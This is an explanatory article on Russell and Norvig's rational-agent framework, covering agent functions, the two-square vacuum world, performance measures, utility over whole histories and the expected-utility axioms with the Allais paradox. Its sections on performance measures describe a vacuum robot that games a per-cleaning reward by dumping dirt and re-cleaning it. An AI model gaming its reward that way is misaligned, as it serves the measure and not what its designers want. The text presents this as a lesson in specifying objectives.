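# Russell and Norvig's Rational Agents and Utility-Based Definitions of Intelligence

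## What are an agent, a percept sequence and an agent function?

In artificial intelligence and economics, a rational agent is something that chooses the actions it expects to turn out best, given what it has observed. The standard account in AI comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook first published in 1995 and now in its fourth edition (2020). The book treats the whole field as the design of such agents. Mathematically, an agent is a function from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next, and a rational agent is one whose function scores best on average. Other researchers have since used the same mathematics to define the best program a limited computer can run, to propose a measure of intelligence, and to describe an agent that would be optimal even in an unknown environment.

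Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses through cameras and acts through motors. A software agent receives files, keystrokes and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets. The definition is very broad. In his survey chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Michael Wooldridge accepts that it covers any control system, even a thermostat that senses "too cold" or "OK" and switches the heating on or off. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

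### The vacuum-cleaner world

The textbook's running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each either clean or dirty. Its sensors detect which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, but not whether the other square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. In the simplest version, sucking always cleans the square, clean squares stay clean, and a move that would take the robot off the edge leaves it where it is.

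A *percept* is what the sensors deliver at one moment. There are four possible percepts here: [A, Clean], [A, Dirty], [B, Clean] and [B, Dirty]. The *percept sequence* is everything the agent has perceived up to now, in order. The *agent function* maps every possible percept sequence to an action. One simple agent function for this world is: if the current square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other square. The same chapter in Russell and Norvig's third edition (2010) tabulates the start of it, and the first six rows come to this:

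| Perceived so far | Next action |
| --- | --- |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [A, Clean], then [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], then [A, Dirty] | Suck |

The last two rows can never come up, because an agent that follows this table moves right on [A, Clean] and so gets its next percept from square B. They are included because an agent function must assign an action to every percept sequence, whatever the environment turns out to be. The first of these rows would matter if the wheels sometimes slipped, and the second would matter if clean squares could become dirty again as well.

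The *agent program* is the code that implements the agent function, which is itself a mathematical object. The *architecture* is the machine that runs the code, with its sensors, actuators, speed and memory. Russell and Norvig sum this up as "agent = architecture + program". Comparing agents also requires a performance measure, which scores what happens to the environment. Because the outcome is often uncertain, the comparison uses the score's *expected value*, which is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

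### The formal version

The textbook keeps its notation light. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), wrote the definitions out in full. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write O(t) for the percept at step t, A(t) for the action at step t, and Oᵗ for the whole run of percepts from step 0 to step t. The agent function f then satisfies

A(t) = f(Oᵗ).

An environment E consists of a set of states, an initial state X₀, a transition function fₑ and a perceptual filter fₚ, which work together like this:

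- X(0) = X₀: the environment starts in its initial state.
- X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t)): the current action and the current state determine the next state.
- O(t) = fₚ(X(t)): the current state determines what the agent perceives, usually with a loss of information.

In the vacuum world a state records where the robot is and whether each square is dirty, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The filter passes on the robot's location and the dirt under it, and drops the condition of the other square. Put the robot in A with both squares dirty, and the rule from the table produces this:

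| Step | State | Percept | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | in A; both dirty | [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| 1 | in A; only B dirty | [A, Clean] | Right |
| 2 | in B; only B dirty | [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| 3 | in B; both clean | [B, Clean] | Left |
| 4 | in A; both clean | [A, Clean] | Right |

The second column is the *state history*. Russell and Subramanian write it as effects(f, E) because the agent function and the environment together fully determine it. At steps 1 and 4, the filter produces the same percept from different states. The percept *sequences* at those steps still differ, so an agent function could respond to them differently, although this one doesn't.

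Everything here is deterministic. Russell and Subramanian say they could drop this assumption, but the exposition would be longer. They can already represent uncertainty in one way, by putting a probability distribution over a set of environments. For example, if nobody knows where the dirt is, the environments in the set differ only in X₀.

They also define precisely how the agent works internally. At each step, the architecture takes the program, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. The program therefore receives one percept at a time, plus whatever it has stored, rather than the whole percept sequence. A program running on a machine *implements* the agent function that maps each possible percept sequence to the actions the program produces in response.

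Timing is part of this. If the program is still computing when the step ends, the action for that step is a null action, and the null action goes into the function like any other. Two programs that reach the same decisions at different speeds therefore implement different agent functions. (For a given machine there are also many agent functions that no program can implement.)

### How large the table is

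One could try to build an agent by storing its function as a lookup table. With P possible percepts and a lifetime of T steps, the table needs a row for every percept sequence of length 1 to T, which comes to P + P² + … + Pᵀ rows. For the vacuum world, with 4 percepts and only 10 steps, the total is 1,398,100. Over the 1,000-step lifetime that the textbook uses elsewhere, the total has more than 600 digits.

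In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) estimate that the table for chess would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴. The fourth edition gives "at least" 10¹⁵⁰ and compares this with the fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour of driving by an automated taxi with a single camera would need a table whose number of entries is a 1 followed by some 600 billion zeros. Nobody could store such a table or fill it in, and no agent could learn the right entries from experience.

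The vacuum cleaner's program is three lines long: if the square is dirty, suck; else if in A, go right; else if in B, go left. It can be this short because the action depends only on the last percept in each sequence, so the table's 1,398,100 rows reduce to four cases. The first edition makes the same point with square roots. A table of them to 15 decimal places is enormous, but a few lines of Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess, can replace it.

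A program can also use its history without storing the whole percept sequence. Suppose the vacuum cleaner should stop once both squares are clean. The program can't determine when to stop from the latest percept alone, but it needs only two bits of memory, which record whether the robot has seen each square clean.

Not every table can be shortened like this. With four possible actions in each row, there are 4 to the power 1,398,100 ways to fill in the ten-step table, a number with more than 840,000 digits. Specifying one of them takes two bits per row, or about 350 kilobytes in all. There are far fewer short programs than tables, so most agent functions, even for this toy world, have no short program. Russell and Norvig say the key challenge for AI is to find smallish programs that produce rational behaviour, which amounts to a bet that the functions worth having are among the regular ones.

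Most of the table is also unused. When the simple vacuum cleaner runs for ten steps from each of the eight possible states, it encounters only 74 of the 1,398,100 percept sequences. The remaining rows describe what it would do in circumstances it never encounters in this world.

### What the agent function leaves out

A vacuum cleaner that looks up its actions in the giant table has the same agent function as one that runs the three-line program, provided both choose their actions within the time step. A machine that reasoned elaborately about dirt and chose the same actions would also have that function. In principle, an experimenter could recover the function by trying every percept sequence and recording the responses, but could not tell from it which of these machines was being tested.

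Russell and Subramanian start from behaviour on purpose. They write that what counts first about an agent is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". This lets them value planning and reasoning only as far as they help an agent act well. It also leaves room for researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system can do the right thing without them. The textbook adds that to specify the agent function is to say "more or less everything there is to say about the agent". That is true of the agent's behaviour, but not of how the agent works or how to build it.

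### Why later authors add past actions

Much of the later literature replaces the percept sequence with the *interaction history*, the full record of percepts and actions in the order they occurred. It also tends to call the agent function a *policy* and to allow a policy to choose actions at random. Including the actions seems redundant if the agent is deterministic, because anyone who knows its function f can reconstruct them from the percepts. The first percept gives the first action, the first two percepts give the second action, and so on.

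If an agent acts randomly, its percept sequence may not be enough to work out its past actions. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner that has lost its location sensor, so its only percepts are [Clean] and [Dirty]. If it reacts only to the current percept and always goes left on [Clean], it gets stuck forever whenever it starts in A. If it tosses a coin to choose between left and right, it reaches the other square in two steps on average. Suppose the coin-tossing robot has perceived [Clean], [Clean]. It must be in A if it moved left and in B if it moved right, but the percept sequence is the same in both cases.

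A better rule would be to toss the coin once and then go the opposite way, which visits both squares within two moves. A policy that receives only percepts and returns probabilities can't express this rule, because at the second step it has to toss again without knowing the first result, and half the time it repeats the same move. With past actions as an input, the rule is easy to write down. (Another way out is to toss all the coins before the start. That amounts to drawing one deterministic function at random, and from then on the percepts fix the actions again.)

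A second reason to record actions applies to deterministic agents too. The transition function in Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the action as an input, so a record of percepts alone is poor evidence about the environment. The sequence [A, Clean], [A, Clean] could come from a robot that did nothing in an ordinary world, or from one that tried to move right but whose wheels slipped. Anyone who wants to learn how an unknown environment behaves, or to run many different agents in the same one, needs the actions in the record. In some environments the percepts already reveal the actions, as when a chess board shows both players' moves.

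Adding the actions makes the table much bigger. With 4 percepts, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 293,203,100,740 interaction histories that end in a percept and call for a next action. For any one deterministic agent, only 1,398,100 of these are consistent with its own choices, one for each percept sequence. In the rest, at least one past action differs from what the agent would have chosen. A designer can use those rows to ask how the agent should carry on after a mistake, which is impossible with percept sequences alone.

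In the 1995 textbook, the agent mapping took only percepts as input, but the skeleton program also recorded each action in memory after choosing it.

### Where the formalism came from

Little of this was new in 1995. Russell and Subramanian call their treatment "fairly standard" and refer readers to a 1987 text by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson. The fourth edition describes that text as an influential exception in a field that had mostly studied pieces of agents, such as theorem-provers and vision systems. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind autopilots and thermostats, had long studied controllers and plants, its terms for agents and environments. But it usually treated the controller as responding instantly, so it didn't need to separate the agent program from the agent function.

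John McCarthy in 1958 and Allen Newell in 1981 contributed an early standard for what an agent should do, which is to take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. The first edition traces the idea of a mapping from percepts to actions back to fields outside AI, namely economics and behaviourist psychology, where researchers such as B. F. Skinner tried to describe organisms purely by their responses to stimuli.

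The textbook's wording has changed over four editions, mostly in small ways. "Effectors" became "actuators", and the "mapping" became the "agent function", a term Russell and Subramanian were already using in 1995. One change looks more substantial. In the first edition, an agent's behaviour "depends only on its percept sequence to date", whereas in the fourth its choice can depend on the percept sequence and on its built-in knowledge. The fourth edition still defines the agent function as a mapping from percept sequences alone, so built-in knowledge affects which function the agent has rather than adding a second input. For example, a vacuum cleaner whose designer knew that clean squares stay clean can have different entries in its table from one whose designer did not.

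## When is an agent rational?

Russell and Norvig define a rational agent one table row at a time. For each possible percept sequence, it selects the action that it can expect to give the highest score on the performance measure, given its percepts so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on four things:

- the performance measure, which defines success
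- what the agent knew about its environment beforehand
- the actions it can perform
- its percept sequence to date

Let s be the percept sequence so far and U the score of the whole state history. The rational action after s is the action a that maximizes E[U | s, a], the expected score if the agent has perceived s, does a now, and acts as well as it can from then on. Computing this expected score requires a *prior*, meaning the probabilities of the possible environments before the agent has perceived anything.

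### What the performance measure scores

In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig insisted that the measure of an agent's performance be "imposed by some authority", meaning outside observers. An agent that judged its own performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself, much as people who fail to win a Nobel Prize may decide that they never wanted one. The fourth edition adds that machines have no desires of their own, so the measure starts out in the mind of the designer or the users.

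The performance measure scores the states that the environment passes through, not the agent's behaviour. Suppose a designer gives a robot vacuum cleaner one point each time it cleans a square. Both squares start clean, but the robot is carrying some dirt that it can dump on the floor. Over 1,000 steps, it can score 500 points by alternately dumping the dirt and sucking it up, while a robot that leaves the floor alone scores none. If the designer instead gives one point per clean square at each step, the robot that dumps dirt gets 1,500 points and the idle robot gets 2,000.

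Russell and Norvig conclude that designers should score what they want in the environment, not how they think the agent should behave. A drawback, which they concede in a footnote to the first edition, is that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt that came off it.

The designer also has to choose when to measure performance. Scoring only the first hour of a shift would favour agents that start fast and then do little. Even over a full shift, an agent that cleans at a mediocre pace all day can have the same average score as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks. Which is better depends on how one values whole histories, a question the textbook leaves as an exercise.

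### The vacuum world in numbers

A short version of the vacuum world is small enough to work out by hand. The robot starts in square A, and each square is initially dirty with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Clean squares stay clean. The robot runs for four steps and, after each action, scores one point for every clean square.

The reflex agent from the previous section sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves. If both squares are dirty, it sucks (1 point), moves (1), sucks (2) and moves (2), for a total of 6. The other three starting states give 8, 7 and 8, so the average is 7.25. This agent always removes the dirt as early as possible, so no agent can do better, and it is therefore rational.

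The performance measure now deducts one point per move. Strictly, this scores an action rather than a state. To fit the definition, we can add an electricity meter to the environment and score its reading instead. The table compares the reflex agent, a robot that checks the other square once and then stops, and a robot that never leaves square A. All three suck up any dirt they find.

| Start (A, B) | Reflex | Check once | Never move |
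| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean, clean | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 |
| clean, dirty | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 4 |
| dirty, clean | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 |
| dirty, dirty | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.25 | 6.25 | 6 |

The reflex agent is now the worst of the three, although its program hasn't changed. *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, a set of slides for an introductory AI course at Drake University, makes the same point about the vacuum agent, which is rational if one only wants a clean environment but not if one also wants to minimise the number of steps.

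**Horizon.** Over three steps the order of the other two agents flips: never moving averages 4.5 and checking once averages 4.25. To see why, suppose the robot is in a clean square A, knows nothing about B, and has n steps left, including this one. Moving costs 1 point. With probability 1/2 it finds dirt, which it can suck up on the next step, so that B is clean for n − 1 steps when it would otherwise have been clean for none. The expected gain from moving is therefore

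(n − 1)/2 − 1,

which is positive for n above 3, zero at 3 and negative below that. In a four-step life, a robot that finds A clean gains half a point on average by going to look. One that finds A dirty has only three steps left after cleaning it, and gains nothing on average. In a three-step life, the corresponding figures are zero and minus half a point.

So the best action can depend on the time as well as the state of the environment, which Russell and Norvig ask students to show in an exercise. With a long life, checking once is clearly best. Over 1,000 steps, the robot that checks once averages 1,998.25, compared with 1,500 for the robot that never moves and 1,000.25 for the reflex agent.

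In another exercise, Russell and Norvig ask whether the best agent needs internal state (memory) when it loses a point for each move. In the version above, it doesn't. The robot always starts in A, so if it is in B, it must already have left A clean, and it can stop whenever it perceives [B, Clean].

If the robot is equally likely to start in either square, [B, Clean] could mean that it has finished or that it has just started and should check A. The best deterministic rule that uses only the current percept is to leave one of the squares when it is clean and stay in the other. This rule averages 6.125 over four steps, compared with 6.25 for a robot that remembers whether it has moved. Over 1,000 steps the gap is much larger, with averages of about 1,749 and 1,998. Randomness can make up most of this difference. A robot without memory that leaves a clean square with a probability of 2% at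 each step averages about 1,955.

### Rationality is not omniscience

A rational agent maximises *expected* performance, whereas a perfect agent would maximise actual performance. Finding B clean leaves the robot with 7 points instead of a possible 8, but doesn't make checking B irrational. In Russell and Norvig's example, a pedestrian acts rationally when he sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic and starts to cross, even though a cargo door then falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. Rationality is defined by expected performance partly out of fairness, but mainly because nobody could build an agent that maximises actual performance unless it could foresee the future.

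In the first edition, Russell and Norvig add that a pedestrian with radar for falling doors, or with a strong enough steel cage, would be more successful but no more rational. Similarly, a robot in the vacuum world with a sensor that shows both squares moves only when B is dirty. Over four steps, with a one-point penalty per move, it averages 6.75 points, compared with 6.25 for the robot without that sensor. Both robots are rational, since each does the best it can with its own percepts.

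The half-point difference is also the most that a robot with the ordinary sensor should give up for an instant glance at B before it acts. Russell and Norvig call such a glance *information gathering*, an action an agent takes to change its future percepts. They use the idea to explain why their definition doesn't permit an agent to cross a busy road without looking, even though its percept sequence contains no truck. Crossing is too risky given such an uninformative percept sequence, and a rational agent would look first because looking raises its expected score.

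### Learning and autonomy

By the same reasoning, a rational agent should learn what it can from its percepts. Russell and Norvig contrast this with two insects that fail to learn. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle continues and mimes plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check it. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times.

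An agent lacks *autonomy* to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. The first edition illustrates this with a clock whose owner flies from California to Australia. The clock shows the wrong time on arrival, but it isn't irrational, because it can't perceive the journey. If the manufacturer had foreseen the trip and built in a correction for that date, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

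Russell and Norvig write that a rational agent should be autonomous, meaning that it should learn from experience rather than rely only on built-in knowledge. This doesn't quite follow from their definition, which counts built-in knowledge as one of the four things that determine what is rational. They acknowledge that an agent in a fully known and predictable environment doesn't need to perceive or learn. An agent that is certain of something false can always choose the best action according to its beliefs and still do badly.

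Suppose the vacuum cleaner is certain that clean squares stay clean, when in fact each one has a 10% chance of becoming dirty at every step. It checks B, stops there and never finds out whether A is dirty again. If its prior had given returning dirt some reasonable probability, going back to look could have been worth the extra move. Autonomy is better understood as a requirement that the agent's prior allow for the designer being wrong.

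### Choosing a function and choosing an action

The numerical comparison above is between whole agent functions, whereas the definition applies to one action at a time. Russell and Norvig call the first a "global" definition of rationality and the second a "local" constraint on the agent's design. The two agree under certain conditions.

Let p(E) be the prior probability of environment E, and U(f, E) the score when agent function f runs in E. The value of the whole function is

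V(f) = Σ p(E) U(f, E), summed over environments.

Now stop the clock at some step and group the environments by the percept sequence s that the agent has received by then. The same value becomes

V(f) = Σ P(s) V(f | s), summed over percept sequences of that length,

where P(s) is the probability that the agent perceives s, and V(f | s) is its expected score given that it has. Changing what f does at s, and after s, can't affect P(s), which depends only on earlier actions. Nor can it affect the other terms in the sum. So if a different action at s, followed by the best later actions, would raise V(f | s) by some amount d, then making that change would raise V(f) by P(s) × d. A function with the highest possible V(f) leaves no such improvement available, so it already takes a best action after every percept sequence that can occur.

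The argument also works in the other direction. At the last step, the agent only has to choose the best action. At the step before, it chooses the best action given that it will choose well at the last one, and so on back to the start. An agent that chooses this way gets the highest possible expected score after each first percept, and therefore the highest average over all first percepts.

In the four-step world with a penalty for moving, a robot that first perceives [A, Clean] has an expected score of 6 if it stays and 6.5 if it goes to check the other square. After [A, Dirty], its expected score is 6 either way. Taking the best action in each case gives an average of 6.25, which is also the score of the best complete agent function.

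The agreement depends on several assumptions:

- **One fixed prior.** The agent has to keep the same prior and update it only on what it perceives. If the robot switched from 50% to 10% for dirt in B without any evidence, it would stay in A, and its average by the original prior would drop to 6.
- **Perfect memory.** A robot that can't remember whether it has moved must use a single entry for [B, Clean] in both situations. Changing that entry then affects several percept sequences at once, and the terms of the sum are no longer separate.
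- **An environment that reacts only to actions.** If something in the environment could read the agent's table and respond to what the agent *would* do after s, a change at s could matter even where s never occurs.

"Best action" also has to mean the action that is best when followed by the best later actions, not by the ones the agent would actually take. Suppose a robot's table makes it ignore any dirt in B. Given the rest of its table, the robot has no reason to go to B, so staying in A is the right choice at every step it reaches. Yet it averages 6 instead of 6.25, because of a mistake in a row that never comes up. Correcting such a row alone makes no difference under the whole-function criterion, because the row has probability zero. The textbook definition is stricter here because it covers every possible percept sequence.

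### Task environments

We can judge whether an agent is rational only after specifying the problem it is solving. Russell and Norvig call this problem the *task environment* and describe it by its performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS). For an automated taxi, the performance measure includes safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit, some of which conflict. The environment includes roads, other traffic, pedestrians and customers. The actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signals, horn and display, and the sensors include cameras and a speedometer.

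They then classify task environments by a handful of properties, which largely determine how hard the problem is. The taxi is difficult in nearly every respect:

| Property | Two-square vacuum world | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the sensors show the whole relevant state? | No | No |
| Are there other agents? | No | Yes |
| Do state and action fix the next state? | Yes | No |
| Can a decision affect later ones? | Yes | Yes |
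| Does the world change while the agent computes? | No, but the score keeps running | Yes |
| Are states, time and actions discrete? | Yes | No |
| Does the agent know how the environment works? | Yes | Mostly |

Some of these answers depend on how one defines the task. Medical diagnosis is a one-off decision if the job is to name a disease from a list of symptoms. If the system also proposes tests and monitors the treatment, each choice affects the next. Likewise, another car counts as an agent, and not just a moving object, if its behaviour is best described as maximising a measure that depends on what the taxi does.

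Designers usually want an agent that works in many environments. A chess program built to beat one opponent might exploit that player's weaknesses and play badly against everyone else. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig therefore define rationality for an *environment class* as the highest average performance over the class, weighted by the probability of each environment. The four starting states of the vacuum world form such a class. Here the designer supplies the probabilities, whereas in the original definition they reflect what the agent knows. An agent can therefore be rational under one definition but not the other if the designer has built in the wrong prior.

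### Five designs for an agent program

The definition of rationality doesn't specify what should be inside the agent. Russell and Norvig describe four basic types of agent program and a way to add learning to any of them.

A **simple reflex agent** applies condition–action rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake", to the current percept. It can choose correctly only if that percept contains everything relevant. On some older cars, a single video frame doesn't show whether the red lights at the back are brake lights or ordinary taillights. A taxi driven by a simple reflex agent would either brake constantly behind such a car or never brake.

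A **model-based reflex agent** keeps an internal state that tracks what it can't currently see. To detect when the brake lights of the car in front come on, it only needs to store the previous camera frame. In general, the agent needs a *transition model* of how the world changes, on its own and in response to the agent's actions, and a *sensor model* of how the state of the world affects its percepts. A vacuum cleaner that remembers leaving square A clean and assumes it is still clean uses a very simple transition model.

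A **goal-based agent** also has a description of the situations it should bring about, and it predicts which actions will lead there. A taxi-driving agent, for example, can't choose a turn at a junction from the state of the road alone, because the correct turn depends on the destination. This design can take more computation than a reflex rule, but it is more flexible, because the agent changes its behaviour when given a new destination, whereas a reflex agent would need new rules.

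A **utility-based agent** replaces the goal with a number for how good each outcome is. A goal only separates success from failure, so it can't determine how much speed to give up for safety, or whether to pursue a likely small success or an unlikely large one. Even in the vacuum world, the goal "both squares clean" doesn't determine whether checking B is worth a point. Comparing expected utilities does determine this, and the answer for three steps differs from the answer for four. The same general procedure works for any explicit utility function, although finding the exact best action usually takes too much computation in practice.

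A **learning agent** uses any of these programs as its *performance element*, which chooses actions, and adds three other parts. A *critic* evaluates the results against a fixed standard, and a *learning element* uses this feedback to modify the performance element. If the taxi swerves left across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the critic reports this and the learning element can add a rule against the manoeuvre. A *problem generator* suggests actions that may be poor in the short run but informative, such as trying the taxi's brakes on different road surfaces.

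### Utility inside the agent, performance measure outside

The first exercise in the 1995 chapter is to explain the difference between a performance measure and a utility function. The National University of Singapore's *Solutions for Tutorial 1* answers that an outside observer uses the performance measure to evaluate the agent, while the agent uses a utility function to evaluate states. There is always a performance measure, though an agent may have no explicit utility function.

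The vacuum cleaner's three-line reflex program is rational when moves carry no penalty, even though it doesn't represent clean floors as good. A utility-based agent does have a representation of what is good, its utility function, which Russell and Norvig call an internalisation of the performance measure. If the utility function agrees with the external performance measure, an agent that maximises its utility is also rational by that measure. If they disagree, better optimisation can lower the agent's performance. A robot whose utility function counts squares cleaned will dump dirt as often as it can to clean it up again, and the more reliably it does this, the lower it scores on a measure of clean floors.

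An agent can't learn from percepts alone which outcomes are good. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a standard by which checkmate counts as a success. Russell and Norvig place this standard conceptually outside the agent, so that the agent can't adjust it to fit its own behaviour. The agent can still learn from the standard. A taxi that gets no tips after a rough ride can learn that violent driving reduces its utility, provided the standard counts lost tips as bad. The fourth edition adds the example of a taxi that blows its horn continuously to warn pedestrians. When people cover their ears or cut the wires to the horn, the taxi has evidence that its utility function needs correcting.

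The performance measure and the utility function can also take different inputs. The performance measure scores a whole sequence of states. In the first edition, utility is a function of a single state, though a footnote allows a sequence for measuring the agent over the long run. Scoring the vacuum world requires the sequence, because the final state is the same whether the robot cleaned the last dirty square at step 2 or at step 4.

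## What does it mean to define utility over whole histories?

Each score in the vacuum world is a number for everything that happens during the robot's life. Russell and Subramanian turn this into a general definition. A *utility function* U takes a complete state history and returns a real number. Running agent function f in environment E produces the history effects(f, E), so the value of f in E is

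V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E)).

If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V(f) is the average of V(f, E) over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities, as in the previous section.

A *perfectly rational* agent for that set of environments has the agent function with the highest value:

f_opt = argmax V(f), over all agent functions f.

The reflex agent, with its average of 7.25 points, is perfectly rational for the four-step vacuum world without a penalty for moving. The formula has no term for the architecture, so the maximum covers every agent function, including those that no real machine could compute before the next percept arrives. Over endless histories, some utility functions have no best agent function.

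Despite its name, Russell and Subramanian's U plays the role of the textbook's performance measure, not of a utility function inside the agent.

### Writing aims as functions of a history

Many aims that sound quite different fit this format:

| Aim | Utility of the history |
| --- | --- |
| Reach a goal | 1 if any state in the history is a goal state, otherwise 0 |
| Keep the floor clean on average | the number of clean squares, averaged over all steps |
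| Meet a deadline | the quality of the work if the agent finishes by step d, otherwise 0 |
| Never visit a place twice | 0 if the robot ever re-enters a place it has left, otherwise 1 |
| Keep a promise | 0 if the robot promises to clean a square by some step and fails to, otherwise 1 |

Writing an aim down like this makes it easier to spot what is missing. The first function gives a robot no reason to hurry. A designer who cares about speed could halve the utility for every step the robot takes. The last function gives the highest utility to a robot that never promises anything.

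Russell and Subramanian treat deadlines mainly as constraints on U rather than as facts about the environment. With a fixed deadline, utility doesn't depend on when the agent acts before the deadline, or on anything it does afterward. They contrast this with a starter's pistol, where the time that matters begins at the signal instead of ending there. If each step of delay lowers utility by c, as when a taxi is kept waiting, then taking the same action at step t₂ instead of t₁ lowers utility by c(t₂ − t₁). This can only be an approximation, because the loss would grow forever and utilities have a finite range. If the deadline is uncertain, the designer averages the utility over the possible deadlines.

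The rule against visiting a place twice shows why a single state may not be enough. Two street-inspection robots can be at the same junction, one having come from the north and the other from the south. Each should avoid the street it just left, so they need different moves even though they are in the same state. More generally, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that even if the next state depends only on the current state and action, the best policy may depend on the agent's entire past because the utility function depends on it.

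A designer can avoid this by storing more in the state. If the state includes a list of the streets visited, it contains everything the robot needs to know about its past. Russell and Subramanian similarly divide the state of an automated mail sorter into a part that determines what happens next and a part that records results, such as which letters are in which bins. If the state includes a complete log, any utility over finite histories becomes a function of the final state, but the set of states becomes much larger. Without this larger state, only some of these aims reduce to a sum of numbers received step by step.

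### Why maximise the expectation?

A designer could judge an agent by the utility of its worst or most likely history instead of its average utility. The usual argument for the average is a theorem about preferences between *lotteries*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Choosing an agent function f amounts to choosing a lottery over histories, because f produces the history effects(f, E) with probability p(E).

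The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- **Continuity.** If M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M if and only if this is still true after mixing the same chance of a third lottery N into both.

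The designer's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each history a number, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply this theorem with finite trajectories of states and actions as the outcomes, which requires no extra assumptions about the trajectories.

The proof constructs u from choices between gambles, assigning the best history a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any history h in between, there is a probability p at which the designer is indifferent between getting h for certain and a gamble that gives the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. Then u(h) = p. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the designer's preferences determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

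The vacuum world shows why the gaps between scores matter. With four steps and a penalty for moving, checking square B once (7, 6, 7 and 5 points) beat never moving (8, 4, 8 and 4) by 6.25 to 6 on average. Squaring all the scores keeps the histories in the same order but changes the averages to 39.75 and 40, so never moving is now better. A ranking of histories therefore doesn't determine which agent is best. Averaging the original points is appropriate only if the designer would, for example, be indifferent between a certain 7 and a coin toss between 6 and 8.

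### The disputed axioms

Independence is the axiom that attracts the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes four major challenges to expected utility, and two of them, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities, lead to violations of Independence or of its counterpart for subjective probabilities. The best-known example is due to the economist Maurice Allais. It offers a choice between A and B, and a separate choice between C and D:

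| Lottery | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No utility function can produce both preferences. The 89% column is the same within each pair, so it cancels, and the difference in expected utility between A and B is the same as between C and D:

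0.1 u($5 million) + 0.01 u($0) − 0.11 u($1 million).

One reply is that the table leaves out regret. Someone who gets nothing in lottery C may regret having turned down a guaranteed million, which would make that outcome worse than getting nothing in A. This reply is easy to make when outcomes are whole histories, since a history can include the offer the person refused. But the axioms rule out less as more such details are allowed to matter, and without some limit on them, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

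Another reply is to accept these preferences as rational and change the formula. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 0.02 and B 0.0121, while C is worth 0.9901 and D is worth 1, so both common preferences, A over B and D over C, are rational under this formula.

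The most widely discussed objection to such theories concerns choices made over time. Suppose a draw first decides whether the 89% event happens, and the person chooses only if it doesn't. They then choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Someone with the Allais preferences plans to gamble if the 89% event would have paid nothing, and to take the certain $1 million if it would have paid $1 million. The remaining choice is the same in both cases, so a person who considers only what can still happen will break one of the two plans.

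The argument that a rational agent can choose one action at a time depended on splitting V(f) into a separate term for each percept sequence. A risk-weighted value doesn't generally split this way, so an agent that maximises it may have to commit to a plan in advance or take into account what might have happened. That is a good practical reason to keep Independence for artificial agents, but it doesn't show that people with the Allais preferences are irrational.

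Completeness is also controversial. Someone may be unable to rank a military career against the priesthood. They aren't indifferent, because a slightly higher military salary wouldn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many think rationality doesn't require Completeness, although most decision theorists think it should be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without breaking the axioms it does require.

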